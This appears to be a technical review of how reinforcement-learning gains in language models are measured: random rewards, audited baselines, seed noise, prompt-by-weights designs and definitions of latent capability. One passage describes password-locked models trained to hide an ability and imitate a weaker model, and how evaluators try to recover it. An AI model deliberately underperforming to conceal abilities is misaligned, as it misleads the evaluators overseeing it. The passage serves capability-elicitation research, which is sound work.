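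Their mathematics explains less than their experiments do. Suppose n of a group's G responses are correct. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the push towards correct answers random rewards destroy, and the average loss is

n(G − n) ÷ G

For a group of G = 16 responses, the loss is 4 when n = 8 are correct and 1.75 when n = 14 are, so a strong model loses less. But perfect rewards would give a push of the same size, n(G − n) ÷ G, so random rewards remove all of it on average. The formula can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

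The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when training used 100 mathematics prompts. When training used 10,000 varied chat prompts, the model's MATH score barely changed and its AMC score fell. An instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model trained on 100 mathematics prompts dropped from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, while its general-knowledge score fell by only about 3 points. Random rewards on a narrow set of prompts seem to strengthen the model's most common behaviors on those prompts, which helps only if those behaviors are good.

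An evaluator can use random rewards as a control without settling this dispute. A random-reward run with the same prompts, settings and number of steps shows how much of a gain depends on correct feedback. The control needs several repeats because individual runs can differ widely.

### What training can reach from a given checkpoint

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use random-reward training to study the starting checkpoint itself. They define a checkpoint's reachability as

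reach(M, B) = the highest average score that any allowed training method can achieve from checkpoint M within budget B

The average is over repeated runs. The answer depends on the budget and on which methods, data and feedback the evaluator allows. By contrast, Li and colleagues' measure of reachable questions involves repeated sampling but no training.

Checkpoints with the same low baseline can improve by very different amounts under the same training. Two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B both scored 3.5% on generated arithmetic word problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

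One possible reason is that a better checkpoint generates better responses during training, which gives it more useful material to learn from. To rule this out, Mao's team trained two checkpoints on identical saved responses with identical random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from only 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each row of the table shows the results of 16 runs.

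| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Best final score | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses, so the difference can't come entirely from the responses. But the 80.0% is a poor summary of the second row, because one run produced most of the gain. The 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, but the best run gained 66.5 and the other 15 averaged about 0.4. Choosing the best run also requires the answer key, even though the rewards did not use it. The average gain is the fairer baseline, and the definition of reachability requires it.

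Another experiment shows that the prompt can bring out useful behaviour even when there is no problem to solve. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a mid-training checkpoint with random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no run scored above 23%. The instruction probably led the model to write in the style of a solution, and some of the random updates then reinforced that style.

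Across OLMo-2's training, the researchers describe three stages:

- **Dormant:** After 34 billion tokens, neither reward helped. Correct rewards added 0.4 points on average and random ones 0.5.
- **Receptive:** At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random ones 4.3.
- **Autodidactic (self-taught):** After another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

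The third stage is not very stable. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. The timing also depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards could bring the model to 97.5% on a lookup task but only 8.5% on arithmetic. SmolLM2-1.7B never reached the third stage in the checkpoints tested.

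Choosing a baseline is especially difficult at the receptive stage. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 2.5%. Random rewards hardly changed that score, but correct rewards raised it to 82% on average. At least 75 points of this gain depended on feedback about correctness. That feedback may have taught the model new arithmetic skills, or it may have reinforced a method the model already used occasionally.

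*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* shows how much occasional success before RL can matter. The researchers rewarded models only for writing a particular film quotation. RL raised the share of attempts that produced it from 3.5% to 99.9% for Qwen2-7B and from 0.5% to 10% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation and learned nothing from RL. After fine-tuning raised its starting rate to 42.8%, RL brought it to 100%.

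Similar differences may explain the two OLMo checkpoints at 3.5%. Mao and colleagues used greedy decoding to measure the checkpoints' scores before training. One checkpoint might solve many more problems than the other in hundreds of attempts, and training with correct rewards could then make those rare solutions common. Comparing the two checkpoints' pass@k before training would test this. Mao and colleagues suggest a related experiment, measuring how random-reward training changes pass@k, because the gains may come from the model more reliably producing answers it could already find.

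## Published gains recalculated against better baselines

Many published gains are measured against a base score that a better prompt or sampling setting would have raised. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers for this problem and published the results as *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*.

### The audit of seven papers

Chandak and his co-authors compared the base score in each paper with another score for the same checkpoint, without running any models themselves. The second score came either from the official Qwen releases, which use solved examples in the prompt, or from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), a standardised re-evaluation without examples. Where a paper described its settings, they also tried to work out what had gone wrong.

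They concluded that most of the seven papers reported base-model scores well below these other measurements. In quite a few cases, the base model's score in the better measurement was higher than the paper's score for its trained model.

All seven papers tried to weaken or replace the usual reward for correct answers. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the audit by Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists a suspected problem with each.

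| Training method | Suspected problem with the base score |
|---|---|
| Random, wrong and other weak rewards | Far below other measurements of the same model |
| Reward for confident predictions | A GSM8K answer format the base model did not follow |
| One training example | Unsuitable temperature, and different procedures before and after training |
| Reward for the model's own certainty | No solved examples and a poor answer format |
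| Reward for giving the reference answer a high probability | Temperature of 0, which Qwen3's documentation advises against |
| Minimising the randomness of outputs | Very low temperature, such as 0.1 |
| Reward for agreement among the model's own answers | Different temperature or prompt before and after training |

In the second row, when the base model could put its GSM8K answers in a box, it scored higher than the trained model.

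The explanations based on temperature are less convincing, because a low temperature doesn't always hurt a base model. In Karan and Du's tests, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 49.6% to 69.0%. The causes given in the audit are guesses, and testing them would require rerunning each evaluation with one setting changed.

### The paper on one training example

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, a gain of 37.6 points. Hochlehnert's team measured the untrained model at 51.7%, which would reduce the gain to 21.9 points. Shao and colleagues got 60.4% from the untrained model by starting every answer with a sentence about using Python, which would reduce the gain to 13.2 points.

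Repetition may help explain the low starting score. The one-example paper reports that about 40% of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model's responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition, compared with about 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A model that gets stuck repeating itself may never state its answer. Shao and colleagues later trained both Qwen2.5-Math models with a reward that only penalised repetition, giving 0 to any response that repeated a string more than ten times and 1 to all others. The models' accuracy rose on MATH-500 and AMC, but the same reward did little for other model families or made them worse.

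The paper also tested putting the training example in the prompt instead. With that one solved problem before each question, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 22.4% to 37.4%. The paper reports that training on the example still beat every result from prompting with it, so training did add something, but its gain on MATH-500 is more usefully measured from 75.4% than from 51.0%. When Shao and colleagues repeated one-example training on the same base model with their own settings, the trained model also scored 75.4%.

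### Recalculating *Spurious Rewards*

*Spurious Rewards*, the best-known paper in the audit, found that even random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao's team measured the untrained model at 49.4% on MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert's team measured it at 64.3%. Using the higher figure as the baseline reduces every gain by 14.9 points.

The version that Chandak and colleagues examined reported gains of 28.8 points with correct labels, 21.4 with random rewards and 16.4 with a reward for format alone. Against a baseline of 64.3%, the gains fall to 13.9, 6.5 and 1.5. The first full preprint, from June 2025, changed some of the figures slightly. The table shows those gains recalculated against 64.3% and against 68.8%, the highest score Shao's team got from the untrained model.

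| Training signal | Score after training | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 | Gain over 68.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| One example | 75.4 | 26.0 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| Wrong labels | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 | −5.6 |

Against the better baselines, the format reward no longer helps, and the claim that random rewards nearly match correct ones becomes much weaker. Random rewards produce 74% of the gain from correct labels when the baseline is 49.4%, 46% when it is 64.3% and 21% when it is 68.8%. The difference between the model trained on correct labels and the one trained on random rewards is 7.7 points whichever baseline is used, because the baseline cancels out. Comparing trained models directly is therefore safer than comparing percentages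 of a gain.

The 2026 conference version by Shao and colleagues still leads with 21.4 and 29.1 points, both measured from the low baseline.

### Why the base score was low

Shao and colleagues had used Qwen's official default prompt, a natural choice. In an appendix to the June preprint, they compared it with four others. One only labels the question "Math Problem:". Two come from SimpleRL-Zoo and the standardised re-evaluation. The fourth begins with a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless text designers use as a placeholder, followed by the question.

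The last column below divides accuracy by the share of readable answers, assuming that no unreadable answer counted as correct.

| Prompt for the untrained model | Accuracy | Answers the program could read | Accuracy on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" label | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| Standardised re-evaluation | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
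| Filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

Unreadable answers explain only a small part of the low score. The filler text raised the share of readable answers by 5.2 points. If readable answers had been no more accurate than before, this would have raised accuracy by about 3 points, but accuracy rose by 19.4. The model must have been writing different solutions, or at least finishing more of them properly.

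The 68.8% is a slightly generous baseline, since the team reports that other randomly chosen prompts did not always help. But with 500 questions and only a few prompts, luck probably explains little of a 19-point difference. The 61.6% matters more for the audit because Shao's team got it using the prompt that produced the disputed 64.3%, and the two scores are within 3 points of each other.

### Whether the trained model would improve too

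A reader of the audit objected that it had corrected only the base model's score. If a better evaluation adds 15 points to any model's score, the trained model's score would rise by the same amount and the original gain would still be right. Settling the question would require running both models under the better settings.

Let δ be the number of points that the better evaluation adds to the trained model. For correct labels, the corrected gain is then

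78.5 + δ − 64.3 = 14.2 + δ

The audit in effect assumed that δ is 0. If δ were 14.9, the gain would return to the published 29.1.

The auditors agreed that it would be better to evaluate the base and trained models the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. Their main question was whether reinforcement learning improves reasoning if changing the inference settings can also raise accuracy. They accepted a milder reading of the audit, in which the papers' conclusions lacked enough evidence but were not shown to be false.

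The objection was correct that comparing scores from different evaluations can't measure what training added. The audit's own point requires less evidence. The untrained model reached 64.3%, which is enough to reject any claim that it needed training to get from 49% to 64%, whatever the trained model would score.

Later evidence suggests that δ is small. Shao and colleagues trained the model again with each of the five prompts, using the same prompt for training and testing. The runs with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended at similar scores, even though they had started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%. If a better prompt added the same number of points to any model, the third run should have finished about 14 points above the first. But these are three different trained models, and nobody tested the model trained with the default prompt on the other prompts.

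Hochlehnert's team did test both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and some other models trained from it, so their results can be compared with the scores the models' developers published. The original base score for Oat-Zero-7B is the one Liu and colleagues measured with the template used in training, and the original SimpleRL-Zoo scores are averages over 32 samples.

| Comparison | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
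|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B on MATH-500, original | 50.6 | 80.0 | 29.4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B on MATH-500, re-evaluated | 64.3 | 79.4 | 15.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo on AIME 2024, original | 8.6 | 24.0 | 15.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo on AIME 2024, re-evaluated | 20.7 | 22.7 | 2.0 |

Under the new evaluation, the base model's scores rose by 13.7 and 12.1 points, while the trained models' scores fell by 0.6 and 1.3, so δ is slightly below zero for these models. The *Spurious Rewards* models share the same base and probably behave similarly. The audit's estimate of roughly 14 points for correct labels is therefore probably about right on this benchmark, although its method could not have established that.

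### How much a score changes between runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues began the re-evaluation by measuring how much a model's score changes from run to run when it samples its answers. They ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws).

Each question is worth 3.3 points on AIME 2024 (30 questions), 2.5 points on AMC 2023 (40 questions), and 0.2 points on MATH-500.

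If a model solves question i with probability p_i, and the test has n questions, the standard deviation of its score from one run to the next is

√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) ÷ n

If a model had a 30% chance of solving each AIME question, its score would have a standard deviation of 8.4 points. A model that always solved the same nine questions and no others would also average 30%, but its score would never change. Real models lie between these extremes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, for example, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

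Hochlehnert's team report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. By the formula, the standard deviation for 30 independent answers is at most 9.1 points, so the larger figures are presumably gaps between the best and worst runs. Researchers who run each model only once could still report a ten-point AIME gain even if training had no effect.

Averaging several runs reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of their number, so ten runs would cut 4.8 points of noise to about 1.5. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for a test as small as AIME. However, more runs can't make up for having only 30 questions, which may not be typical of others even if the score on them is precise.

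Settings that papers seldom report also affected scores. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p by up to 8. The same model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Switching between two evaluation programs left one model's score at 26.6% but changed another's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

### Which gains survived

For the final comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the temperature and top-p and chose a template for each model, then read all answers with the same program. They averaged ten runs on the AIME and AMC tests and three on the others. The table shows some of the resulting gains, in points.

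| Starting checkpoint and trained model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Oat-Zero | 15.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SimpleRL-Zoo | 12.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LIMR | 12.2 | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleRL-Zoo | 13.3 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.3 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 2.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, STILL-3 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
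| R1-Distill-1.5B, Open-RS1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

The MATH-500 gains over the Qwen base models clearly remain, since they are many times larger than the variation between runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero also kept nearly all of its AIME gain on the 2025 problems. The re-evaluation therefore suggests that reinforcement learning can improve base models even when measured against the right baseline.

Hochlehnert's team could not confirm most of the reported gains from reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B. This checkpoint had already been trained on long written solutions, so it is not a base model in the usual sense and had less to gain from learning to answer properly. The Open-RS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench, but Hochlehnert's team found no statistically significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks.

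Some of their negative verdicts may be too strict. They note that the improvements fall inside the range of scores from repeated runs of the starting model, but averages of ten runs vary much less than single runs. STILL-3's 6.0-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times its standard error, calculated from the reported deviations, which would normally count as evidence of an improvement on those 30 questions. Its gains elsewhere were under 2 points, so the overall verdict on it may still be fair.

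The re-evaluation attributes the weak results on AIME 2025 to overfitting to older tests. That is plausible for LIMR, which gained 10 points on the 2024 problems and nothing on the 2025 ones. However, the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also scored lower on the 2025 problems, at 8.7% compared with 20.7% on the 2024 ones, and reinforcement learning can't have caused that drop. The 2025 test may be harder for these models, or the base model may have seen some of the 2024 problems in pretraining.

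Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that most of the RL-trained models scored below Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions, and suggested that instruction tuning alone might be enough. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 79.4% for Oat-Zero. But as Shao and colleagues note, Qwen's instruction-tuned models were also trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore shows that Qwen's full training recipe works better than these smaller ones, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary.

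Even a standardised evaluation can give a poor baseline. The base Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500 and its SimpleRL-Zoo version scored 12.0%, while the instruction-tuned version reached 57.5%. Such low scores on a fairly easy test suggest that the prompt didn't suit the base model or its SimpleRL-Zoo version. The 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also below the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues got by prompting with the question alone.

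The measured gain also depends on the number of attempts per question. DeepScaleR led R1-Distill-1.5B by 9.0 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but by only 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. On AMC, its 6.1-point lead became a 1.7-point deficit at ten attempts. The re-evaluation presents these results as evidence that training did not make the models' answers less varied. That may be right up to ten attempts, but the shrinking lead looks much like the start of the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found with far more attempts.

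### Three ways to pair models and prompts

The audit and the reply to it both depend on which pairs of scores one is willing to subtract. An evaluator who tests a base model and a trained model with the same two prompts has four scores to choose from.

| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | B0 | B1 |
| Trained model | T0 | T1 |

A matched design gives both models the same prompt and reports T0 − B0 or T1 − B1, which is how much training changed the model's score under that prompt. A company that can't change the prompt in its product needs this number. But the change can be very different under another prompt, and a matched design doesn't show that.

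A best-for-each design compares the models' highest scores. It measures what training adds for someone willing to look for a good prompt, which is usually what claims of new abilities refer to. The evaluator has to search equally hard for both models and choose the prompts on questions that aren't used for scoring. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend this approach for temperature and top-p, but with each model's settings fixed across all the tests, so the evaluator can't pick a lucky setting for each benchmark.

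A crossed design reports all four scores. It also shows why the gain is as large as it is, because the full difference between the untrained model with the old prompt and the trained model with the new one splits into three parts:

T1 − B0 = (B1 − B0) + (T0 − B0) + (T1 − T0 − B1 + B0)

The combined effect of the new prompt and the new weights has three parts: the effect of the prompt on the base model, the effect of the new weights under the old prompt, and the interaction. The interaction is the combined effect minus the sum of the two separate effects. It is negative when training and prompting fix the same weakness, and positive when each works better with the other.

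Two experiments described earlier include all four scores. Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested Olmo-3-32B on MATH-500 before and after reinforcement learning, with and without an opening cue, under two prompts. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to put GSM8K answers in a box, then asked for answers marked with either hash signs (prompt 0) or a box (prompt 1).

| Experiment | B0 | B1 | T0 | T1 | Prompt or cue | Weights | Interaction | Total |
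|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, boxed-answer prompt, cue added | 46.0 | 91.5 | 54.3 | 92.4 | +45.5 | +8.3 | −7.4 | +46.4 |
| Olmo, training prompt, cue added | 69.8 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 89.8 | +15.4 | +19.9 | −15.3 | +20.0 |
| Qwen, hash signs changed to box | 77.7 | 91.7 | 56.4 | 92.3 | +14.0 | −21.3 | +21.9 | +14.6 |

In the second row, the cue adds 15.4 points to the base model's score but only 0.1 to the trained model's, because training had already taught the model to begin its answers well. The gain from training is 19.9 points when neither model gets the cue and 4.6 when both do. Both figures are correct, and which one counts as the "real" effect of training depends on what the number is for.

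By contrast, the measured gain from training increases in the Qwen row. Box training hurt the model only when the prompt asked for hash signs, so changing the prompt raises the trained model's score by 35.9 points and the untrained model's by 14.0.

The interaction doesn't belong to the prompt or the weights alone. One convention is to split it equally, which would credit the weights with 12.3 of the 20.0 points in the second row. The weights' share would be 19.9 points if the whole interaction were assigned to the prompt, and 4.6 if it were assigned to the weights. Reporting all four scores is better than choosing one of these splits, since readers can then make the subtraction they need.

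A crossed design adds little work because it needs no additional training. For AIME with ten runs, it takes 1,200 responses instead of 600. However, its estimate of the interaction is noisier than a simple difference. If each average has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 2.1, and the interaction, which combines four, has a standard error of 3.0. An interaction of 3 or 4 points on AIME would therefore be weak evidence of a real effect.

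The trained checkpoint must also stay the same across the row. In their prompt experiments, Liu and colleagues and Shao's team trained each model with a different prompt and tested it with that same prompt. Those runs don't measure both T0 and T1 for a single checkpoint, so they can't show how one trained model responds to a change of prompt.

### A partial control for the prompt

Li and colleagues measured part of this grid in their study of realized and reachable questions. They took the questions that the base model answered correctly in at least one sample but got wrong with its default procedure. They then counted how many the trained model answered correctly, first with its native prompt format and then with the base model's prompt.

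| Question set | Eligible questions | Correct with native format | Correct with shared base prompt | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 125 | 58 (46.4%) | 24 (19.2%) | 41.4% |
| DART | 85 | 24 (28.2%) | 12 (14.1%) | 50.0% |

The last column is the number of correct answers with the base model's prompt divided by the number with the native format.

The 41.4% and 50.0% figures exclude every question that the base model already answered correctly, including any that the trained model then got wrong. Because a net gain subtracts those losses, the figures don't show how much of the whole accuracy gain remains under a common prompt. In the four main comparisons in the same paper, the losses ranged from 6 to 24 questions, so they could change the result considerably. The DART figure also rests on only 24 successes.

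The control shows that the trained model's success depends heavily on its prompt, but this doesn't establish that format produced the other half of the improvement. The base model's prompt may handicap a model trained with a different prompt, as hash signs did in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

The comparison lacks the base model's score with the trained model's format. The questions were selected because the base model had failed them under its default prompt, so its score starts at zero and a different prompt can only raise it. If it answered 20 of the 125 GSM8K questions with the new format, much of the apparent effect of training on them would come from the prompt. If it answered only two or three, the rest of the effect would have to come from the new weights or from the combination of weights and format.

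## When a capability may be called latent

A capability is latent if the model had it before reinforcement learning. When a better prompt raises the base model's score as much as reinforcement learning does, whether it is fair to call the capability latent depends on how much help the evaluator gave the model.

A usable definition has to name the help. Let E be a class of permitted elicitations, such as all prompts of up to 1,000 tokens that contain no answers to the test. Let B be a budget for attempts, labelled questions and compute, and let τ be the accuracy that counts as being able to do the task. An ability is latent in a model, relative to E and B, if

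acc(model, default use) < τ ≤ highest acc(model, e) for any e in E that costs at most B

The elicitation gap is the right-hand score minus the left-hand one. Olmo-3-7B scored 42.2% on MATH-500 without an opening cue and 77.9% with one, so if τ is 70%, the ability is latent relative to two-token openings. On AIME 2024, the same cue raised the model's score only from 12.0% to 23.3%. The RL-trained version scored above 30%, but if τ is 30%, nobody has shown that the ability was latent relative to two-token openings.

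A larger class or budget can turn an apparently absent ability into a latent one, but never the reverse.

### What a failure can show

One working elicitation proves that an ability is latent. Proving it absent would require ruling out every elicitation in the class, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. The claim that reinforcement learning taught a model something new therefore always means that the ability is new relative to the elicitations someone tried.

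If a model fails a question 256 times in a row, its success rate on that question is probably below about 1.2% under the prompt, temperature and token limit used. More attempts under the same settings don't show how often it would succeed under others.

An experiment by METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, illustrates how a low score can understate what a base model can do. On 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as repairing a server, the pretrained GPT-4 scored about 5% in a simple scaffold with a demonstration in its prompt. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had post-trained, scored about 30% in the same scaffold. METR puts the effect of post-training at 26 points, but says it spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and expects that more work would shrink the gap. Although METR had good reason to want a high score, the 5% is only a lower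 bound on the base model's ability, so it can't show that OpenAI's training taught the rest.

A failure to elicit a capability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the evaluator knows how often the method misses capabilities that are present. To check this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered it fully. When they had no demonstrations but could score answers, reinforcement learning often worked too.

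In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made the ability harder to recover. Prompting still recovered it on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a code-writing task. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the model lacked the coding ability.

These tests may overstate how well the methods work, though. The researchers hid the abilities with a short round of training, and another short round may undo that more easily than it brings out an ability a base model never learned to express.

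### Without limits, everything is latent

Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 gives every possible text some probability above zero, so a correct proof of any theorem would turn up eventually. If the proof has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of one half, the expected number of attempts has 302 digits. The model can also produce the proof if the prompt includes it and asks for a copy. Calling a capability latent therefore means little if any number of samples or any prompt is allowed.

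Models differ in whether they can work out the answer to a mathematics question. Asking whether a model "contains the information" doesn't capture this difference because, as Mao and colleagues point out, a question with one right answer already determines that answer, so formally no information is missing.

The answer key in a pass@k test is outside help too. Using it to pick one response out of k supplies up to log2(k) bits of information, which is 13.3 bits for 10,000 samples. An AIME answer contains only about 10 bits, so picking from 10,000 samples could in principle supply the entire answer.

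### Five limits on four cases

The table tries five possible limits on four ways of raising a base model's score.

| Limit | Two-token cue | Eight solved examples | 10,000 samples, best one counts | Fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers to test questions | Passes | Passes | Fails, since the key picks the winner | Passes |
| Same help for every problem | Passes | Passes | Fails, since the choice differs each time | Passes |
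| Few bits of outside information | Passes | Unclear | Fails over a whole test | Depends on what the model absorbs |
| Bounded attempts | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Minimum success rate | Depends on the score | Depends on the score | Fails if successes are rare | Depends on the score |

The second limit resembles a rule in METR's (2024) example guidelines for evaluators, which separate spurious failures from real ones. A failure is spurious if a bug fix, a little training or one piece of text added to every prompt would correct it, as when a model doesn't know how its tools work. It is real if the model needs hints particular to each task. Evaluators may fix spurious failures even during the test, but may work on real ones only with separate practice tasks. By this rule, a mismatched template or a missing box is a spurious failure. METR hadn't tested whether failures divide this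 neatly, and describes the advice as informed guesses.

Requiring a prompt to be the same for every question and to contain no test answers is not enough by itself. An algebra textbook pasted in front of every question meets both conditions, yet a model that needed it would be learning algebra from it. Counting the bits of information supplied from outside the model rules out the textbook. The search that found Olmo's cue chose one of 20 openings, which supplies 4.3 bits for the whole test, while choosing the best of 10,000 samples on each of 500 questions can supply about 6,600 bits.

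An ability that a cue brings out is the clearest case of a latent ability. A two-token cue can't convey how to solve 500 different problems, and the search that found the cue didn't use the answers.

Eight solved examples contain far more text, and some of it could teach a method. But in the GSM8K experiment described earlier, solved examples closed 97% of the gap between the model's scores before and after RL. A modern model would hardly learn grade-school arithmetic from a few examples, so "latent" seems right for that capability. The term would be less safe for an obscure technique that the examples explain.

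Li and colleagues' weaker term "reachable" fits better than "latent" when a base model writes only one valid solution in 10,000 attempts. The model did write the solution, but nobody could use that ability without already having a way to recognise the right answer. An ability must meet a minimum success rate to count as latent rather than reachable.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions stays within most of the limits, but it is still the hardest case to judge because the solutions might teach the skill or just show the model what kind of answer to write. One check would be to train an early pretraining checkpoint on the same solutions. If it gained as much as the finished base model, the solutions probably taught the skill. If only the finished model gained, it probably had the skill already, although it might just learn faster.

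### Measuring elicitation in bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct measurement for this fourth case in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A model can score the same before training whether an ability is latent or absent, so they measure how much the model has to absorb from the training data to improve.

A correct label to which the model gives probability p costs −log2(p) bits, so a label with a probability of 25% costs 2 bits and one with 50% costs 1. The evaluator records what each training label costs just before the model first learns from it, finishes training, and measures the average cost on new questions. Excess description length (EDL) is then

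EDL = total cost of the n training labels − n × average cost of a test label after training

Suppose two hypothetical models are trained on four-option questions. Both start by guessing, at 2 bits per label, and end at 0.5 bits, which means they give the right option a probability of about 71%. The first drops to 0.5 bits after five examples and stays there for the remaining 95, so its EDL is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 bits. The second improves steadily over 10,000 examples, with an average excess of 0.75 bits, so its EDL is 7,500 bits. The two models' starting scores and final scores match, but the first model almost certainly had the ability already.

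Random labels give an EDL of about zero on average, because memorising them doesn't help the model answer new questions. A single example can still remove a lot of ambiguity. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one demonstration shows the model which of these the evaluator wants.

Learning an answer format causes an early burst of EDL unrelated to the skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They also stress that the result depends on the training algorithm. A small EDL with a large improvement is therefore good evidence of a latent ability, while a large EDL is weaker evidence against one, because it could come from a badly chosen learning rate.

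Two experimental papers suggest that the difference is large in practice. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits, often from a single example, can bring out much of a model's best performance when the ability is already there, while teaching a new ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead limits the number of trained parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, which is too little to encode much mathematics but enough for an instruction such as "answer the question, then stop". Some of that half may well come from fixing formatting and stopping problems that a better prompt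 would also have fixed.

EDL is defined for labelled examples, so it would need some adaptation for reinforcement learning, but a rough upper bound is easy to calculate. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per response, so the 24,000 rollouts that GRPO used on each task in the GEPA study supplied at most 24,000 bits about correctness. This limit is small compared with the information supplied by pretraining but far larger than what a cue supplies, so the training could have taught the model something.

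### Why safety testers and RL researchers choose different baselines

Safety testers worried about weak elicitation before the argument over RLVR began. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured gains from prompts, tools and scaffolds on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If an enhanced model trained with compute C matches an unenhanced model trained with compute C′, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

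Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several kinds of question. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so on those questions tool use helped as much as multiplying training compute by more than 20. By the same measure, solved examples were equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, though less on other tests. Step-by-step prompting was equivalent to more than 9 times on many benchmarks, and an agent scaffold to more than 10 times on HumanEval.

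Davidson and colleagues place little weight on any single figure here, because they took the figures from other people's experiments on models from 2023 and earlier. The figures also vary widely by task. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following and none on many other language benchmarks, so an elicitation gap measured on one kind of task is weak evidence of the gap on another.

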